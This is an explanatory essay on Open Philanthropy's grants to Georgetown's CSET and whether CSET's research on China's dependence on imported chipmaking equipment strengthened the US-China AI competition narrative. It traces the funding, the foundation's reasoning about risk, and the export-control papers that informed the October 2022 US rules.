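# Did Safety Philanthropy's Funding of Georgetown's CSET Strengthen the US-China AI Competition Narrative?

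## CSET, its funder and the question of an AI race with China

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is a think tank in Washington, DC, within Georgetown University's Walsh School of Foreign Service. Its researchers study how artificial intelligence, advanced computing and biotechnology affect national security, and they write for the officials who make policy on those technologies. CSET opened in January 2019 with a $55 million grant from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that feared advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Less than four years later, several people from CSET had helped design the US rules restricting China's access to the best AI chips. Did money meant to make AI safer help turn AI into a contest with China, and if so, did the contest make the world more dangerous?

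### What CSET does and who runs it

CSET's founding director, Jason Matheny, had run the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, the research agency of the US intelligence community. He also served on the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress created in 2018. In Georgetown University's *Q&A With Jason Matheny*, he recalled making high-stakes decisions about new technologies with less data and analysis than he wanted, a gap CSET was meant to fill. The center was large for its field from the start, and Georgetown titled the launch announcement *Largest U.S. Center on Artificial Intelligence Policy Comes to Georgetown*.

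CSET had two employees in December 2018. Its review of its first three years counted 53 full-time staff and 165 reports, and CSET (2023) reported that the staff had grown to 63. The current staff page, *Our Team*, lists 56 people, seven of them non-resident fellows or affiliates, so the center is now slightly smaller than at its peak.

CSET does more than write reports. It employs data scientists and a translation manager, and in its first three years it produced 357 translations of Chinese and Russian documents, including China's 14th Five-Year Plan and a series of articles on 35 "stranglehold" technologies that China could not make at home. It also publishes free data tools, such as a map of the world's scientific literature. In 2023 its staff gave more than 300 briefings and testified eight times. Past audiences include the Pentagon's AI office, the intelligence committees of both houses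 of Congress, and the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. Helen Toner, who has been at CSET since its founding, said in ChinaTalk's *Helen Toner Takes the Reins at CSET* (2025) that her colleagues seek out the relevant policymakers and work with their teams on legislation. She added that officials value CSET's papers partly because they are public, which makes them easier to share than classified reports.

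Matheny left for a White House post in February 2021, and Dewey Murdick, who had led the data science team, became director that summer. Toner succeeded him on an interim basis on September 2, 2025, according to CSET's *Helen Toner Named Interim Executive Director* (2025). She still had the interim title when she testified before the Senate Judiciary Committee in April 2026, but the staff page now lists her as Executive Director. Toner worked at Open Philanthropy before CSET and once sat on OpenAI's board. She told ChinaTalk that she comes from the AI safety community but that most of her team is not "AGI-pilled", meaning convinced that AI with roughly human-level general ability is close. So most of the people doing the research never worked from the worry about catastrophe that motivated the funder.

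CSET's funding has also changed. Its *2024 Annual Report* (2025) lists Open Philanthropy as the only donor in the top bracket, $10 million or more. *Annual Report 2025* (2026) does not list it among the 2025 donors. The largest gifts that year came from Craig Falls and Google.org. Nvidia, the chip designer whose sales to China the export rules restrict, gave between $1,000 and $15,000.

### Why a foundation worried about catastrophe paid for it

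Open Philanthropy grew out of a partnership between GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017) and changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025. When it announced the new name, it said it had given more than $4 billion since 2014 (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

The foundation's work on AI began in 2015 and centered on "transformative AI", software that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. In 2016 the foundation estimated at least a 10 percent chance that such AI would arrive by 2036. Berger and Oehlsen recall in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* that this estimate felt bold at the time. They write that the foundation worries most about people using AI to design biological weapons or entrench a dictatorship, humans losing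 control of AI agents, and military change so fast that a crisis escalates by accident.

None of this obviously explains why the foundation would pay for analysts who read Chinese budget documents. The best clue is a historical example in *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far*, a 2020 post by the foundation's Luke Muehlhauser, who had investigated the CSET grant. In 1991 the Soviet Union was collapsing with more than 27,000 nuclear weapons on its territory. Two American foundations, Carnegie and MacArthur, funded a task force on the danger. Ash Carter and others wrote its report, and Carnegie's president arranged for them to present it to Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. The senators then introduced a law, drafted with Carter's help, that funded the dismantling of arsenals in former Soviet states. By 2013 the program had eliminated more than 7,600 warheads. Muehlhauser offered this only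 as an example of how much technology policy can achieve and did not suggest that AI resembles unsecured warheads.

Open Philanthropy also thought that security officials focused too much on technological superiority, which it said does nothing to prevent accidents or arms races. Its grant page, *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, expressed the hope that credible advisers could correct this. On paper, then, the grant was partly meant to discourage racing. But the foundation was not simply opposed to competition. In 2025 Berger and Oehlsen wrote that it was "very important" for democracies to stay ahead of authoritarian states in AI.

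### Talking about a race, and racing

Two different things go by the name "AI race", and much of the argument about CSET goes wrong by mixing them up.

The competition narrative presents AI as a contest between the United States and China that one side must win. It is now so common in Washington that it appears in headlines as background. Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race Is About Much More than Nvidia* (2026) takes the race for granted and argues about its stakes. The title of a Brookings discussion from two months earlier, *Can we slow down AI without losing to China?* (2026), treats the contest as an obstacle that any plan for caution must overcome.

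Race dynamics are behavior in which rivals cut precautions or speed up because they fear losing. A company that shortens its safety testing because a competitor is about to release a similar model is in a race in this sense, even if both companies are in San Francisco and neither mentions China. Conversely, a senator can give speeches about beating China for years without any laboratory changing its schedule.

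Talk of competition with China can encourage racing. Toner told ChinaTalk that the American AI industry now uses that competition to justify "everything from faster data center permits to avoiding AI regulation." If such arguments succeed, the talk has led to faster development and lighter rules, but that has to be shown case by case. Competitive language is easy to find in CSET's work. In a 2019 interview, Matheny listed "scientific and industrial competitiveness" as the first of its research streams, though he also asked how countries could cooperate on safety while they compete. In 2025 the center held a symposium on how the United States wins the global technology competition. None of this language shows whether anyone took fewer precautions because of it.

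### Compute, chips and export controls

CSET's best-known work is about hardware. Training a modern AI system means building it by running an enormous number of calculations over large amounts of text, images or other data. The finished system runs more calculations every time someone asks it a question. "Compute" is the computing power that both require, and nearly all of it comes from specialized chips.

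Governments are interested in chips because they are physical. Tens of thousands of advanced chips have to be made in a factory and shipped to a data center, whereas an algorithm can leak in an email. The factories are also hard to build because they depend on very specialized machines, especially the photolithography tools that print circuit patterns onto silicon with light. CSET's analysts found that China had spent heavily on its own chip industry but still relied on the United States and its allies for this equipment. The equipment is therefore a chokepoint, meaning an input that few countries can supply and nobody can do without.

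Export controls forbid the sale of listed goods or technology abroad, or require the seller to get a license first. A government can restrict chips, which limits the compute a rival can buy now, or chipmaking equipment, which limits the chips the rival can make later. The US controls of October 2022 restricted both. Either kind of control is less effective if the rival can buy from another supplier, so CSET argued that the United States would have to act with partners such as Japan, the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea, depending on the item.

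### From a grant to a safer or more dangerous world

Between Open Philanthropy's money and any change in the danger from AI lie five links.

1. The money produced the research. Grant records and CSET's annual reports bear on this, and there is little reason to doubt it: Open Philanthropy was the main funder. Murdick said when CSET announced new funding in 2021 that the money freed researchers from short-term deliverables, and the center credits that freedom for its early start on chips. Jordan Schneider, who hosts ChinaTalk, thinks CSET exists only because funders trusted Matheny, in which case the man mattered as much as the money.

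2. The research changed policy, or changed how people talk. For policy, the method is process tracing: following an idea from a report to a briefing, to an official, to the text of a rule, and checking each step. CSET reports that its findings went into the CHIPS for America Act, a law to support American chipmaking, and that 19 former staff and students had moved into public service within three years. These are claims from a brochure that also thanks donors, so they need confirmation from outside. For language, researchers can count words in newspapers and official documents over time.

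3. The change would not have come anyway. This is the counterfactual, and the evidence for it is mostly chronology: what officials were already doing before CSET existed, and who else was making the same case. Toner says that when she entered the field around 2017 the security establishment was already turning toward competition with China, with AI as one small part of it. She has an interest in that being true, since it clears CSET of starting anything. Yet CSET also says that "shockingly little research existed" in 2019 on chips as a security matter. Both statements can be right. Washington might have chosen rivalry without any help and still have needed someone to point at the lithography machines.

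4. The change altered how fast or how carefully people develop AI. Here the evidence is about outcomes, such as the number of advanced chips China can buy or make, the compute its companies train with, and the precautions that developers on both sides take or skip. Formal models of races help by showing which effects to expect under which conditions. They can't show which effects happened.

5. The net effect raised or lowered the risk. No dataset settles this one. It takes the outcomes, the models and a judgment about which dangers matter most, and people who agree on every fact above can still disagree here.

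Muehlhauser called the problem with the last link "sign uncertainty", meaning uncertainty about whether reaching a goal would do good or harm. In his example, a $1 million grant has a 60 percent chance of doing nothing and a 40 percent chance of producing 100 units of benefit. It is worth 40 units on average, or $25,000 per unit. But if success might backfire, the 40 percent could split into, say, a 25 percent chance of gaining 100 units and a 15 percent chance of losing 100. The grant would then be worth 10 units, at $100,000 each. Its chance of having an influence would still be 40 percent, but its expected value would fall by three quarters because that influence might be harmful. The Nunn-Lugar program hardly had this problem, since reducing the number of poorly guarded warheads is about as clear a gain as policy offers. It is much harder to judge whether slowing China's chip industry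 does good or harm.

The third link matters because, if the United States would have imposed the same controls at the same time without CSET, the grant deserves neither credit nor blame for them, however they turned out.

### Timeline, 2017 to 2026

- June 2017: Open Philanthropy becomes an independent organization.
- 2018: Congress creates the National Security Commission on AI.
- January 2019: CSET begins work at Georgetown under Jason Matheny.
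- February 28, 2019: Georgetown and Open Philanthropy announce the new center, the latter in a short post by Muehlhauser (2019), in *Supporting a New Technology Security Policy Think Tank*.
- September 2019: CSET publishes its first papers.
- February 2021: Matheny leaves for the White House.
- July 2021: CSET names Dewey Murdick as director.
- August 2021: New funding brings CSET's total above $100 million for 2019 to 2025.
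- October 7, 2022: The United States restricts sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them.
- November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- September 2, 2025: Helen Toner becomes interim executive director of CSET.
- November 18, 2025: Open Philanthropy becomes Coefficient Giving.
- April 22, 2026: Toner testifies before the Senate Judiciary Committee, an appearance noted on CSET's *Helen Toner* page.
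- November 2026: A scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, prompts calls in Congress for a tougher crackdown on chip exports to China, according to Atlantic Council's *Huang is back at Nvidia* (2026).

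## What the funder said it was paying for

Open Philanthropy made three grants to CSET totaling $101.92 million. In January 2019, it committed $55 million over five years to launch the center. It added $8 million in January 2021 and another $38.92 million over three years that August. CSET announced the last grant as $42 million, about $3 million more than Open Philanthropy's figure.

The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation also made three grants to CSET totaling $5.275 million, roughly a nineteenth of Open Philanthropy's total. The first paid for a program on AI and cybersecurity called CyberAI, according to Hewlett's *Georgetown University* grant page. When Hewlett renewed that program in 2022, it listed "geostrategic competition centered around cyber and AI" as one of three areas of study. So CSET also had money from outside AI safety to study rivalry between states. The third grant,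 a small one in 2024, went to the center as a whole.

| Funder | Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | January 2019 | $55,000,000 | Launching CSET, over five years |
| Hewlett Foundation | November 2019 | $2,000,000 | CyberAI, over two years |
| Open Philanthropy | January 2021 | $8,000,000 | General support |
| Open Philanthropy | August 2021 | $38,920,000 | General support, over three years |
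| Hewlett Foundation | March 2022 | $3,000,000 | CyberAI, over three years |
| Hewlett Foundation | October 2024 | $275,000 | CSET as a whole, for one year |

In its 2023 donor list, CSET reported that Open Philanthropy had given more than $100 million and every other donor $6 million or less. Even if all the others gave the maximum in their listed ranges, Open Philanthropy supplied more than 80 percent of the total.

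The Hoya, Georgetown's student newspaper, reported in 2021 that the latest grant would sustain CSET through 2025. The center has since turned to a wider group of donors. CSET's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists Craig Falls and Google.org in the top bracket, which starts at $1 million and has no ceiling. Former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the Hewlett Foundation each gave between $100,000 and $1 million, and Apple and the defense companies Leidos and Forterra gave less. If every donor gave the minimum for their bracket, the year's gifts totaled about $2.4 million, whereas Open Philanthropy's grants averaged $14.6 million a year from 2019 to 2025. Falls and Google.org may have given far more than the minimum. If they didn't, CSET was probably still spending money from earlier gifts. CSET's *Funding Policy* still shows Open Philanthropy as the only donor above $10 million, but that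 list appears to count all gifts since 2019.

The change of donors hasn't reduced CSET's interest in China. Toner wrote in the annual report that in 2026 the center would be "doubling down" on its analysis of the American and Chinese technology sectors. Open Philanthropy's money built the team that does this work, but the team evidently wanted to continue it even without a new gift from the foundation in 2025.

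### The case for the grant in 2019

Open Philanthropy reasoned that if AI kept advancing quickly, government officials would have to make large decisions about funding and regulation, and that these would depend on details nobody could yet foresee. It therefore wanted officials to have good advisers before they needed them. It called the grant "an excellent bet" and the best chance it expected for some time to fill this gap in advice.

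The foundation's complaint that security officials cared too much about technological superiority echoed Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the Navy. In *Technology Roulette* (2018), written for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Danzig accepted that the US military has strong reasons to want better technology than its adversaries, but he denied that superiority is the same as security. Superior weapons may deter an enemy from attacking, but they can't deter accidents, which nobody decides to cause.

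Danzig went further and argued that the pursuit of superiority makes accidents more likely. Other countries usually acquire a new technology soon after someone invents it, and he expected many of them to spend less on safety than the United States does. As complex and poorly understood systems multiply, they interact in ways their designers didn't plan. He thought the usual reassurance, keeping a human in the loop, was of little and declining benefit. He wanted the Pentagon to plan for accidents, design systems that can recover from failure, and work with its opponents on reporting systems, shared controls and treaties.

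This argument's implications for export controls are unclear. If the danger comes from powerful technology reaching people with lower safety standards, keeping advanced chips from them might help. But Danzig's own remedy was to help opponents control the technology they have, which is harder to arrange with a government while trying to hold back its chip industry.

Open Philanthropy had already paid for outreach about Danzig's report, and it used his terms on the CSET grant page. It thought some of the most important risks from advanced AI were accidents or "emergent effects", Danzig's term for effects that appear only in a whole system, not in any of its parts. He gave the First World War as an example. The foundation's examples were arms-race dynamics and "use it or lose it" first strikes, in which a country attacks because it expects to lose its weapons if it waits. The foundation warned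 that "the single-minded pursuit of technological superiority" could make such risks much worse.

CSET's stated goals were rather different and mentioned neither accidents nor arms races. The center planned to track technology abroad, "with particular focus on developments in countries of interest to U.S. policy communities", to write for and brief officials, and to prepare people for key policy roles. The page mentions China three times, all in the biographies of the founding team. William Hannas had been the main China science and technology analyst at the CIA's Open Source Enterprise. Toner had studied the Chinese AI sector from Beijing, and Michael Sulmeyer had worked at the Pentagon on strategic stability between the United States, Russia and China. Anyone who read those biographies in 2019 should have expected a lot of research on China, so CSET did not take up the subject only after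 it received the money.

The grant's connection to safety therefore depended heavily on who did the work. Open Philanthropy expected this team to give "safety-conscious advice" while doing work that, if done by others, might only help officials pursue superiority.

### The risk that Open Philanthropy did not list

The foundation published four reservations about the grant, none of which was that CSET might feed a race with China. The first was that advice on AI might be premature, because so little was known about the technology's benefits and risks. The second was that CSET might draw attention to AI and so bring on heavy regulation too early. The other two were that the center depended on Matheny and that new organizations run into problems nobody predicts.

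This looks like a real gap, mainly because the foundation had already recognized both of the relevant risks. It named arms-race dynamics as a danger of AI, and it recognized that a think tank can do harm just by directing officials' attention to a subject. But it applied the second risk only to regulation. A report on China's progress in AI could just as easily alarm officials into speeding up AI development as into regulating it.

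The idea was not obscure, either. Seven weeks after Open Philanthropy announced the grant, an article in Foreign Affairs (2019) argued that the real danger of the supposed AI arms race was that countries would believe in it and rush unsafe systems into use, not that they would fall behind. The article came too late to inform the January award, but it applied worries that Danzig and the foundation already had.

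The page's four reservations don't include the risk that CSET might inflame a great-power rivalry, but this is weak evidence that nobody had thought of it. CSET's staff reviewed the page before publication, which would have made the risk awkward to mention there. The foundation may have discussed it internally and left it out. In 2019 the foundation also saw CSET as a remedy for the obsession with superiority, so the obvious fear was that CSET would fail, not that it would make things worse.

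The same silence about risks is harder to excuse in August 2021. By then CSET had published more than 120 reports, including its early work on chips, so the foundation could judge the center by its work rather than its plans. The public explanation for the $38.92 million is a few sentences long and mentions no risks.

These documents are evidence of the foundation's intentions, not of the grant's effects. A foundation can fear an arms race and still fund work that speeds one up, or overlook the danger without making it worse. The foundation also had limited power to carry out its intentions. CSET says that officials' questions and its own staff's judgment determine its research agenda. Tessa Baker, CSET's director of operations, told The Hoya that the foundation could trust the center to pursue the mission stated in the grant agreement, but that mission is broad enough to allow many different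 reports.

### What happened when Matheny left

One of Open Philanthropy's four reservations was that Matheny might leave CSET. It thought he was "unusually attentive to risks from emerging technologies" and combined this with government experience to a unique degree. If he left, it wrote, it "would need to reconsider" its support for CSET's plans and its alignment with them.

He left in February 2021, about two years into the five-year grant and a month after the foundation's $8 million award. CSET announced his White House appointment on March 8, according to Nextgov's *Biden's Latest Tech Appointments* (2021). He served there until June 2022, the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reported. Murdick became CSET's director in July 2021, and the foundation's largest renewal followed in August.

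Open Philanthropy had promised only to reconsider, and it probably did so before approving a new grant after the change of director. But the public text for the renewal mentions neither Matheny nor his departure. The original grant had well over two years to run, so the foundation could have waited to see what Murdick did with the center. Instead it committed another $38.92 million within about a month of his appointment. Murdick had been at CSET from the start, as director of data science, so he was not a stranger to the foundation.

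The stated reasons for the renewal come from CSET, the recipient. Murdick told The Hoya that the first grant had been "basically a risk" and that the new one was "validation funding" for policy impacts that were starting to accrue. In its announcement, CSET also credited its policy outcomes and noted that former staff now worked at the National Security Council and elsewhere in government. Preparing people for such jobs had been one of the original goals. By that measure, Matheny's move to the White House was a success for the grant, though it also meant losing the person who had made the grant seem safe.

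### Why influence isn't enough

Late in 2020, shortly before the second grant, Muehlhauser worked through the numbers for a grant that might backfire. He took his $1 million grant with a 40 percent chance of 100 units of benefit, worth 40 units on average, and added a 20 percent chance of 100 units of harm. The chance of no effect fell from 60 to 40 percent:

(0.4 × 100) + (0.2 × −100) = 20 units

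The price of a unit of benefit doubles, from $25,000 to $50,000. The chance of a large benefit is unchanged, at twice the chance of a large harm, but the chance of having any effect rises from 40 to 60 percent. The second grant is therefore more influential but worth half as much. If the possible harm were 200 units instead of 100, the grant would be worth nothing.

The same arithmetic can describe a grant like CSET's. Let *p* be the chance that a think tank changes policy and *q* the chance that a change, if it comes, is for the better. If good and bad changes are equally large, at 100 units, the grant's expected value is:

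100 × *p* × (2*q* − 1)

In Muehlhauser's second case, *p* is 0.6 and *q* is two-thirds, which gives his 20 units. If the think tank is very good at its job and *p* is 0.9, the grant is worth 30 units with *q* still at two-thirds. It is worth nothing with *q* at one-half, and does 18 units of expected harm with *q* at 0.4. When *q* is below one-half, greater influence makes the expected result worse.

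A real think tank gives several kinds of advice, which makes this less severe. Suppose CSET's work on AI accidents reliably produced 20 units of value and only its work on competition was risky. Then *q* could fall to about 0.39 before the whole grant had a negative expected value. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate which evidence to look for. CSET's citations, briefings and alumni in government are evidence about *p*, as is nearly everything Murdick meant by validation. They provide very little evidence about *q*, which is the main issue in the dispute over export controls.

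Muehlhauser wrote that he met sign uncertainty more often in AI governance than in some of the foundation's other areas, such as technical research on making AI systems behave as intended. The uncertainty was often great enough that the foundation passed over a goal altogether. It preferred to fund research into which goals were worth pursuing, training for people who might work on AI policy, a few goals it had come to believe in, and better advice for governments. He listed CSET under advice for governments and gave "great power technology competition" as an example of what the advice should cover, so by 2020 the foundation was openly paying for work on competition.

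It is reasonable to think advice is safer than advocacy if officials want roughly what the funder wants, because well-informed officials should make fewer mistakes whatever the right policy turns out to be. But Open Philanthropy had said in 2019 that many security officials wanted technological superiority too much. An accurate account of where China's chip industry is weak helps such officials increase that superiority. For the grant to work as intended, CSET had to inform officials and also change what they worried about.

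### Caution, competition and the case for a lead

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and helped lead it for years, described the underlying disagreement in *How to make the best of the most important century?*, a 2021 essay on his blog, Cold Takes. He imagined AI that could automate most scientific and technological progress, and wrote that people who want its arrival to go well tend to see the problem through one of two frames.

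The caution frame is about how carefully people develop such AI. Karnofsky most feared that AI with its own goals would push humanity aside. His second fear was a world in which rival countries, all with extremely advanced technology, expand and attack because each fears what the others will do. Both outcomes seem more likely if everyone hurries. Someone who thinks this way will want to build trust between the major powers, slow investment in AI and push back against hawkish foreign policy.

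The competition frame is about who develops advanced AI first. The leading government could make decisions that shape the world for a very long time, so it matters whether that government is authoritarian and whether it understands the risks. Someone who thinks this way may want to speed up AI development in less authoritarian countries or in companies with wiser leaders.

Karnofsky gave weight to both competition and caution but feared that people would overrate competition. He thought they find it more exciting to help the good guys beat the bad guys than to help everyone avoid a shared disaster, and are too sure who the good guys are. Working to get ahead is also lucrative, and falling behind a frightening rival is easier to picture than a machine with the wrong goals. These are good reasons to expect that when a think tank writes about China for security officials, its findings that support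 competing will be more popular than those that support caution, whatever its researchers intended.

But he also conceded that a person could accept the caution frame and still want haste now, so that one country gets far enough ahead to slow down later and make its systems safe. This is the best argument that a funder worried about racing could welcome chip controls. The controls might widen the American lead by slowing China instead of speeding up the United States, and a wider lead would leave more time for safety work.

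The second step is the weak point, because a lead makes caution easier but someone still has to choose it. A rule about what companies may sell to China doesn't oblige an American laboratory to spend an extra month on testing. The leader may not feel secure enough to slow down, or it may be racing a domestic rival that the controls don't affect. Restricting a rival's technology is also the sort of adversarial move that proponents of the caution frame usually advise against. Karnofsky expressed the same sign uncertainty when he wrote that helping one country get ahead in AI "could make things better or worse".

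People's views on chip controls depend partly on how hard they think it will be to make advanced AI safe. Those who expect it to be easy can focus mostly on who leads, while those who expect it to be very hard have reason to fear a rush by anyone. Karnofsky cited an informal survey sent to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk. Respondents' estimates of the chance that AI safety problems would drastically worsen the future ranged from below 5 percent to above 95 percent, with others spread between. Specialists disagreed so much that Open Philanthropy could not have derived a view on chip controls from its concern about safety alone.

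### The foundation's position today

The foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, has since emphasized competition more. In 2019 it warned against the single-minded pursuit of superiority, and in their 2025 essay Berger and Oehlsen wanted democracies to stay ahead. These positions are compatible, since a country can seek a lead without doing so single-mindedly, but Berger and Oehlsen don't explain in the essay how to keep an advantage without encouraging others to race for it.

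Berger and Oehlsen say the scramble for AI competitiveness and chips has happened since ChatGPT's release, and that the foundation had always expected AI to become a source of intense economic and military competition. They don't discuss whether any of its grantees contributed to this competition. They say the foundation deliberately funded people who disagreed with one another about the risks and the remedies, which is a reason not to read CSET's reports as statements of the foundation's views.

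Their list of valuable work includes research into international institutions and ways for countries to coordinate. It also includes the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, a bipartisan proposal they cite because it would require large AI developers to adopt certain safety and security practices. The foundation wants AI safety to keep the support of both American parties, which may be why it is comfortable with safety rules in a bill with that title.

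## What CSET's semiconductor reports argued

CSET made its case about chips in a series of papers between December 2019 and January 2021, most of them by its researchers Saif Khan and Carrick Flynn. The first, a short brief titled *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States* (Khan, 2019), identified photolithography tools as the weakest point in China's chip supply. In February 2020, *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence* (Flynn, 2020) compared possible controls on software, data, chips and chipmaking machines, and found that only the machines were a promising new target. *Agile Alliances* (Imbrie, Fedasiuk et al., 2020), published the same month and co-written by Tarun Chhabra, later a White House official, listed ten projects for the United States and its allies, the third of which was "Exploit hardware chokepoints." In April, Khan and Flynn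 (2020) set out the full argument in *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*, published with Brookings. *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Khan, 2021) turned that argument into a long list of policy options.

These papers assumed that hardware matters to AI. Ben Buchanan, another CSET researcher who went on to the White House, explained why in August 2020 in *The AI triad and what it means for national security strategy*, which described machine learning as computing power executing algorithms that learn from data (Buchanan, 2020). In an article on the same idea, CSET complained that policymakers compared data to oil and treated compute as "a boring commodity." China was doing well in data and algorithms, so compute was the input where the United States and its allies had a clear advantage, and one they could withhold. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses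 on AI safety, listed Buchanan's paper as a core reading.

### The machines China had to import

Chipmakers label each generation of manufacturing with a length in nanometers (nm). A smaller number means a newer generation, which fits about twice as many transistors (the switches that do the calculating) in the same area. Each generation has cost more to produce than the last, and most companies have dropped out. Khan and Flynn counted 94 companies that made, or planned to make, chips at 180 nm or below, the standard of 1999. At 5 nm, the standard of 2020, there were three: TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States, which was still some years from making 5 nm chips.

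A leading-edge chip factory cost more than $10 billion. Khan and Flynn preferred an estimate that equipment made up as much as 80 percent of that cost, though they noted an industry figure of 57 percent. American, Japanese and Dutch companies sold more than 90 percent of the world's chipmaking equipment, and Chinese companies sold about 2 percent. Flynn put the US share of the market at 47 percent, Japan's at 30 percent and the Netherlands' at 17 percent.

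Even fewer companies sold the most advanced photolithography tools. Argon fluoride immersion machines, which shine an ultraviolet laser through a layer of water, print chips from 45 nm down to 7 nm. Only ASML, a Dutch company, and Nikon of Japan sold them. Mass production at 5 nm requires extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which use light of a much shorter wavelength. ASML was the only supplier. It made a few dozen a year and charged more than $100 million for each. The United States made neither kind of machine, although it dominated several others that a chip factory needs.

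Khan reasoned in 2019 that if the suppliers withheld both kinds of photolithography machine, along with the most advanced tools for other steps, Chinese factories would eventually make nothing better than 90 nm chips. Leading-edge AI chips were typically 16 nm or smaller. Training a leading AI system could already cost tens of millions of dollars on the best chips and orders of magnitude more on older ones. Chinese developers would therefore keep buying foreign chips.

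The purpose of the scheme was to let governments choose who got those chips. End-user controls forbid sales to particular buyers, such as the Chinese military, and end-use controls forbid sales for particular purposes, such as weapons. These controls do little if the buyer can order a similar chip from a factory in Shanghai. If the only suitable factories are in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States, their governments can allow sales to a Chinese carmaker while blocking sales to a weapons laboratory.

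Khan and Flynn estimated how far equipment controls would set China back. Chinese companies had 15.2 percent of the world's chipmaking capacity measured in silicon wafers, but only 3 percent measured in transistors, a measure that gives more weight to advanced chips. They calculated that controls would reduce these shares to 10.6 percent and 0.2 percent.

Khan and Flynn calculated the second number by excluding every Chinese factory that made chips at 45 nm or below. They assumed that machines already in China would wear out and that Chinese companies couldn't maintain them without foreign help, so the number is less of a forecast than it looks. By January 2021 Khan was more cautious. He expected advanced capacity to "freeze in place or even shrink" and said it was more speculative that the machines would not be repaired. He also noted that Chinese factories were stockpiling equipment.

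### Equipment first, chips later

These papers recommended continuing to sell AI chips to most buyers in China. Flynn argued that broad controls on chips would be counterproductive unless governments controlled chipmaking equipment first, because they would push China to make its own chips. He pointed to the Sunway TaihuLight supercomputer. When the US government stopped Intel from supplying processors for it, its builders used a Chinese design instead, possibly made with imported machines. TaihuLight was the world's fastest supercomputer for two years, and hundreds of millions of dollars that Intel might have earned went to the Chinese industry.

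Khan and Flynn put the same warning in a note and wrote in the main text that democracies should keep exporting chips "for peaceful commercial purposes," but not to the Chinese military or surveillance state. In 2021 Khan added supercomputing centers, human-rights violators and anyone collaborating with the military to the exceptions. He argued that cutting off civilian buyers would harm China's broader economy unnecessarily and could do severe and irreparable damage to American chip companies. Private Chinese buyers spent hundreds of billions of dollars a year on American and allied chips, while the Chinese state gave its domestic industry about $15 billion a year in subsidies. Continued sales would keep most of that private spending from going to Chinese chipmakers.

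A ban on selling advanced chips to any Chinese buyer takes effect sooner, but it uses up the leverage that the equipment controls were meant to preserve, because a supplier can't threaten to cut off a customer it has already cut off. It also gives every Chinese technology company, not just the state, a reason to pay for domestic chips. The October 2022 controls adopted the first half of CSET's proposal and went well beyond the second.

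The distinction was still debated in Washington. Three months after those controls, the Center for a New American Security, or CNAS (2023), argued that decoupling was not enough and that the United States would do better to keep China dependent on American technology, so that it could deny access when necessary. Khan and Flynn had proposed a similar approach in 2020.

But they had never ruled out chip controls altogether. Khan wanted governments to track sales of advanced AI chips and check who was renting large amounts of compute from cloud companies, since a Chinese buyer could use a shell company to rent chips it wasn't allowed to buy. His plan left future governments free to define dangerous uses broadly. A government that came to see most advanced AI as militarily useful could expand controls on particular uses into a near-ban while still following the plan's original logic.

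### Allies, substitutes and lost sales

The plan depended on the Netherlands and Japan because only Dutch and Japanese companies sold the critical photolithography machines. Both countries had little obvious reason to support it, since China provided 15 percent of ASML's revenue and 28 percent of Nikon's. The Dutch government had already declined to renew ASML's license to ship an EUV machine to China, a decision Khan and Flynn called "commendable." But immersion machines were a bigger business, and governments usually granted licenses to export them.

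Imbrie and colleagues asked allied officials about working with the United States on AI, and 15 officials from 11 countries and the European Union replied. Four-fifths considered the United States a reliable partner, but some said its desire to "win" against China was an obstacle to cooperation. The published country results include no Dutch answers. The Japanese respondent was interested in a common policy on technology transfer but not in coordinating the screening of foreign investments. Washington could not tell from these results whether the Dutch or Japanese government would stop licensing exports of immersion lithography machines.

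If the Dutch refused, Khan's fallback was for the United States and Japan to withhold other equipment, such as tools for inspecting chips or etching them one layer of atoms at a time. He admitted that this would probably work for a shorter time, because China had better prospects of building these machines than photolithography tools. He also thought American participation would make the request more persuasive, since US companies would be giving up sales too. But he advised governments against controlling an item if any country that made it wouldn't join, or if China could make it itself.

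China's ability to replace the machines was hardest to judge. The Chinese government planned to spend $150 billion on chips over ten years, but only 8 percent of the first $12.7 billion from one state fund went to equipment and materials. Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, the leading Chinese maker of photolithography tools, had a 90 nm machine that no factory used for mass production. Khan thought China mainly lacked people with hands-on experience, which neither money nor stolen blueprints could quickly supply. He estimated in 2021 that China would need at least a decade to build a commercial EUV machine.

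The case of Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese memory-chip maker, supported Flynn's view. When the US government restricted exports to it in 2018, American and Dutch suppliers withdrew their support staff and its new $6 billion factory stopped work. This is a better precedent for equipment controls than TaihuLight, but it involved a single factory that was still installing its machines. Established chipmakers had trained engineers and time to build up stocks. Flynn was also reassured that existing equipment controls hadn't led China to develop substitutes on a large scale. But officials usually granted licenses for machines a generation or two old, so China had never had to replace most of them, and its past behavior was weak evidence of what it would do if the licenses stopped.

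Khan also cited a 1986 CIA estimate that the Soviet Union had spent $2 billion to acquire more than 3,000 pieces of Western chipmaking equipment despite export controls. He reasonably treated this as a case where stricter enforcement could have worked, but it also suggests that stopping a determined buyer takes a lot of enforcement.

The decade estimate for EUV has held up so far. Reuters reported a Chinese prototype in December 2025, but CNAS's *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025) put its commercial use no earlier than 2030. However, *The Lithography Loophole* (Fedasiuk and Torres, 2026) reported that Chinese companies are starting to make near-frontier chips with older lithography machines, which Khan and Flynn had also wanted to withhold.

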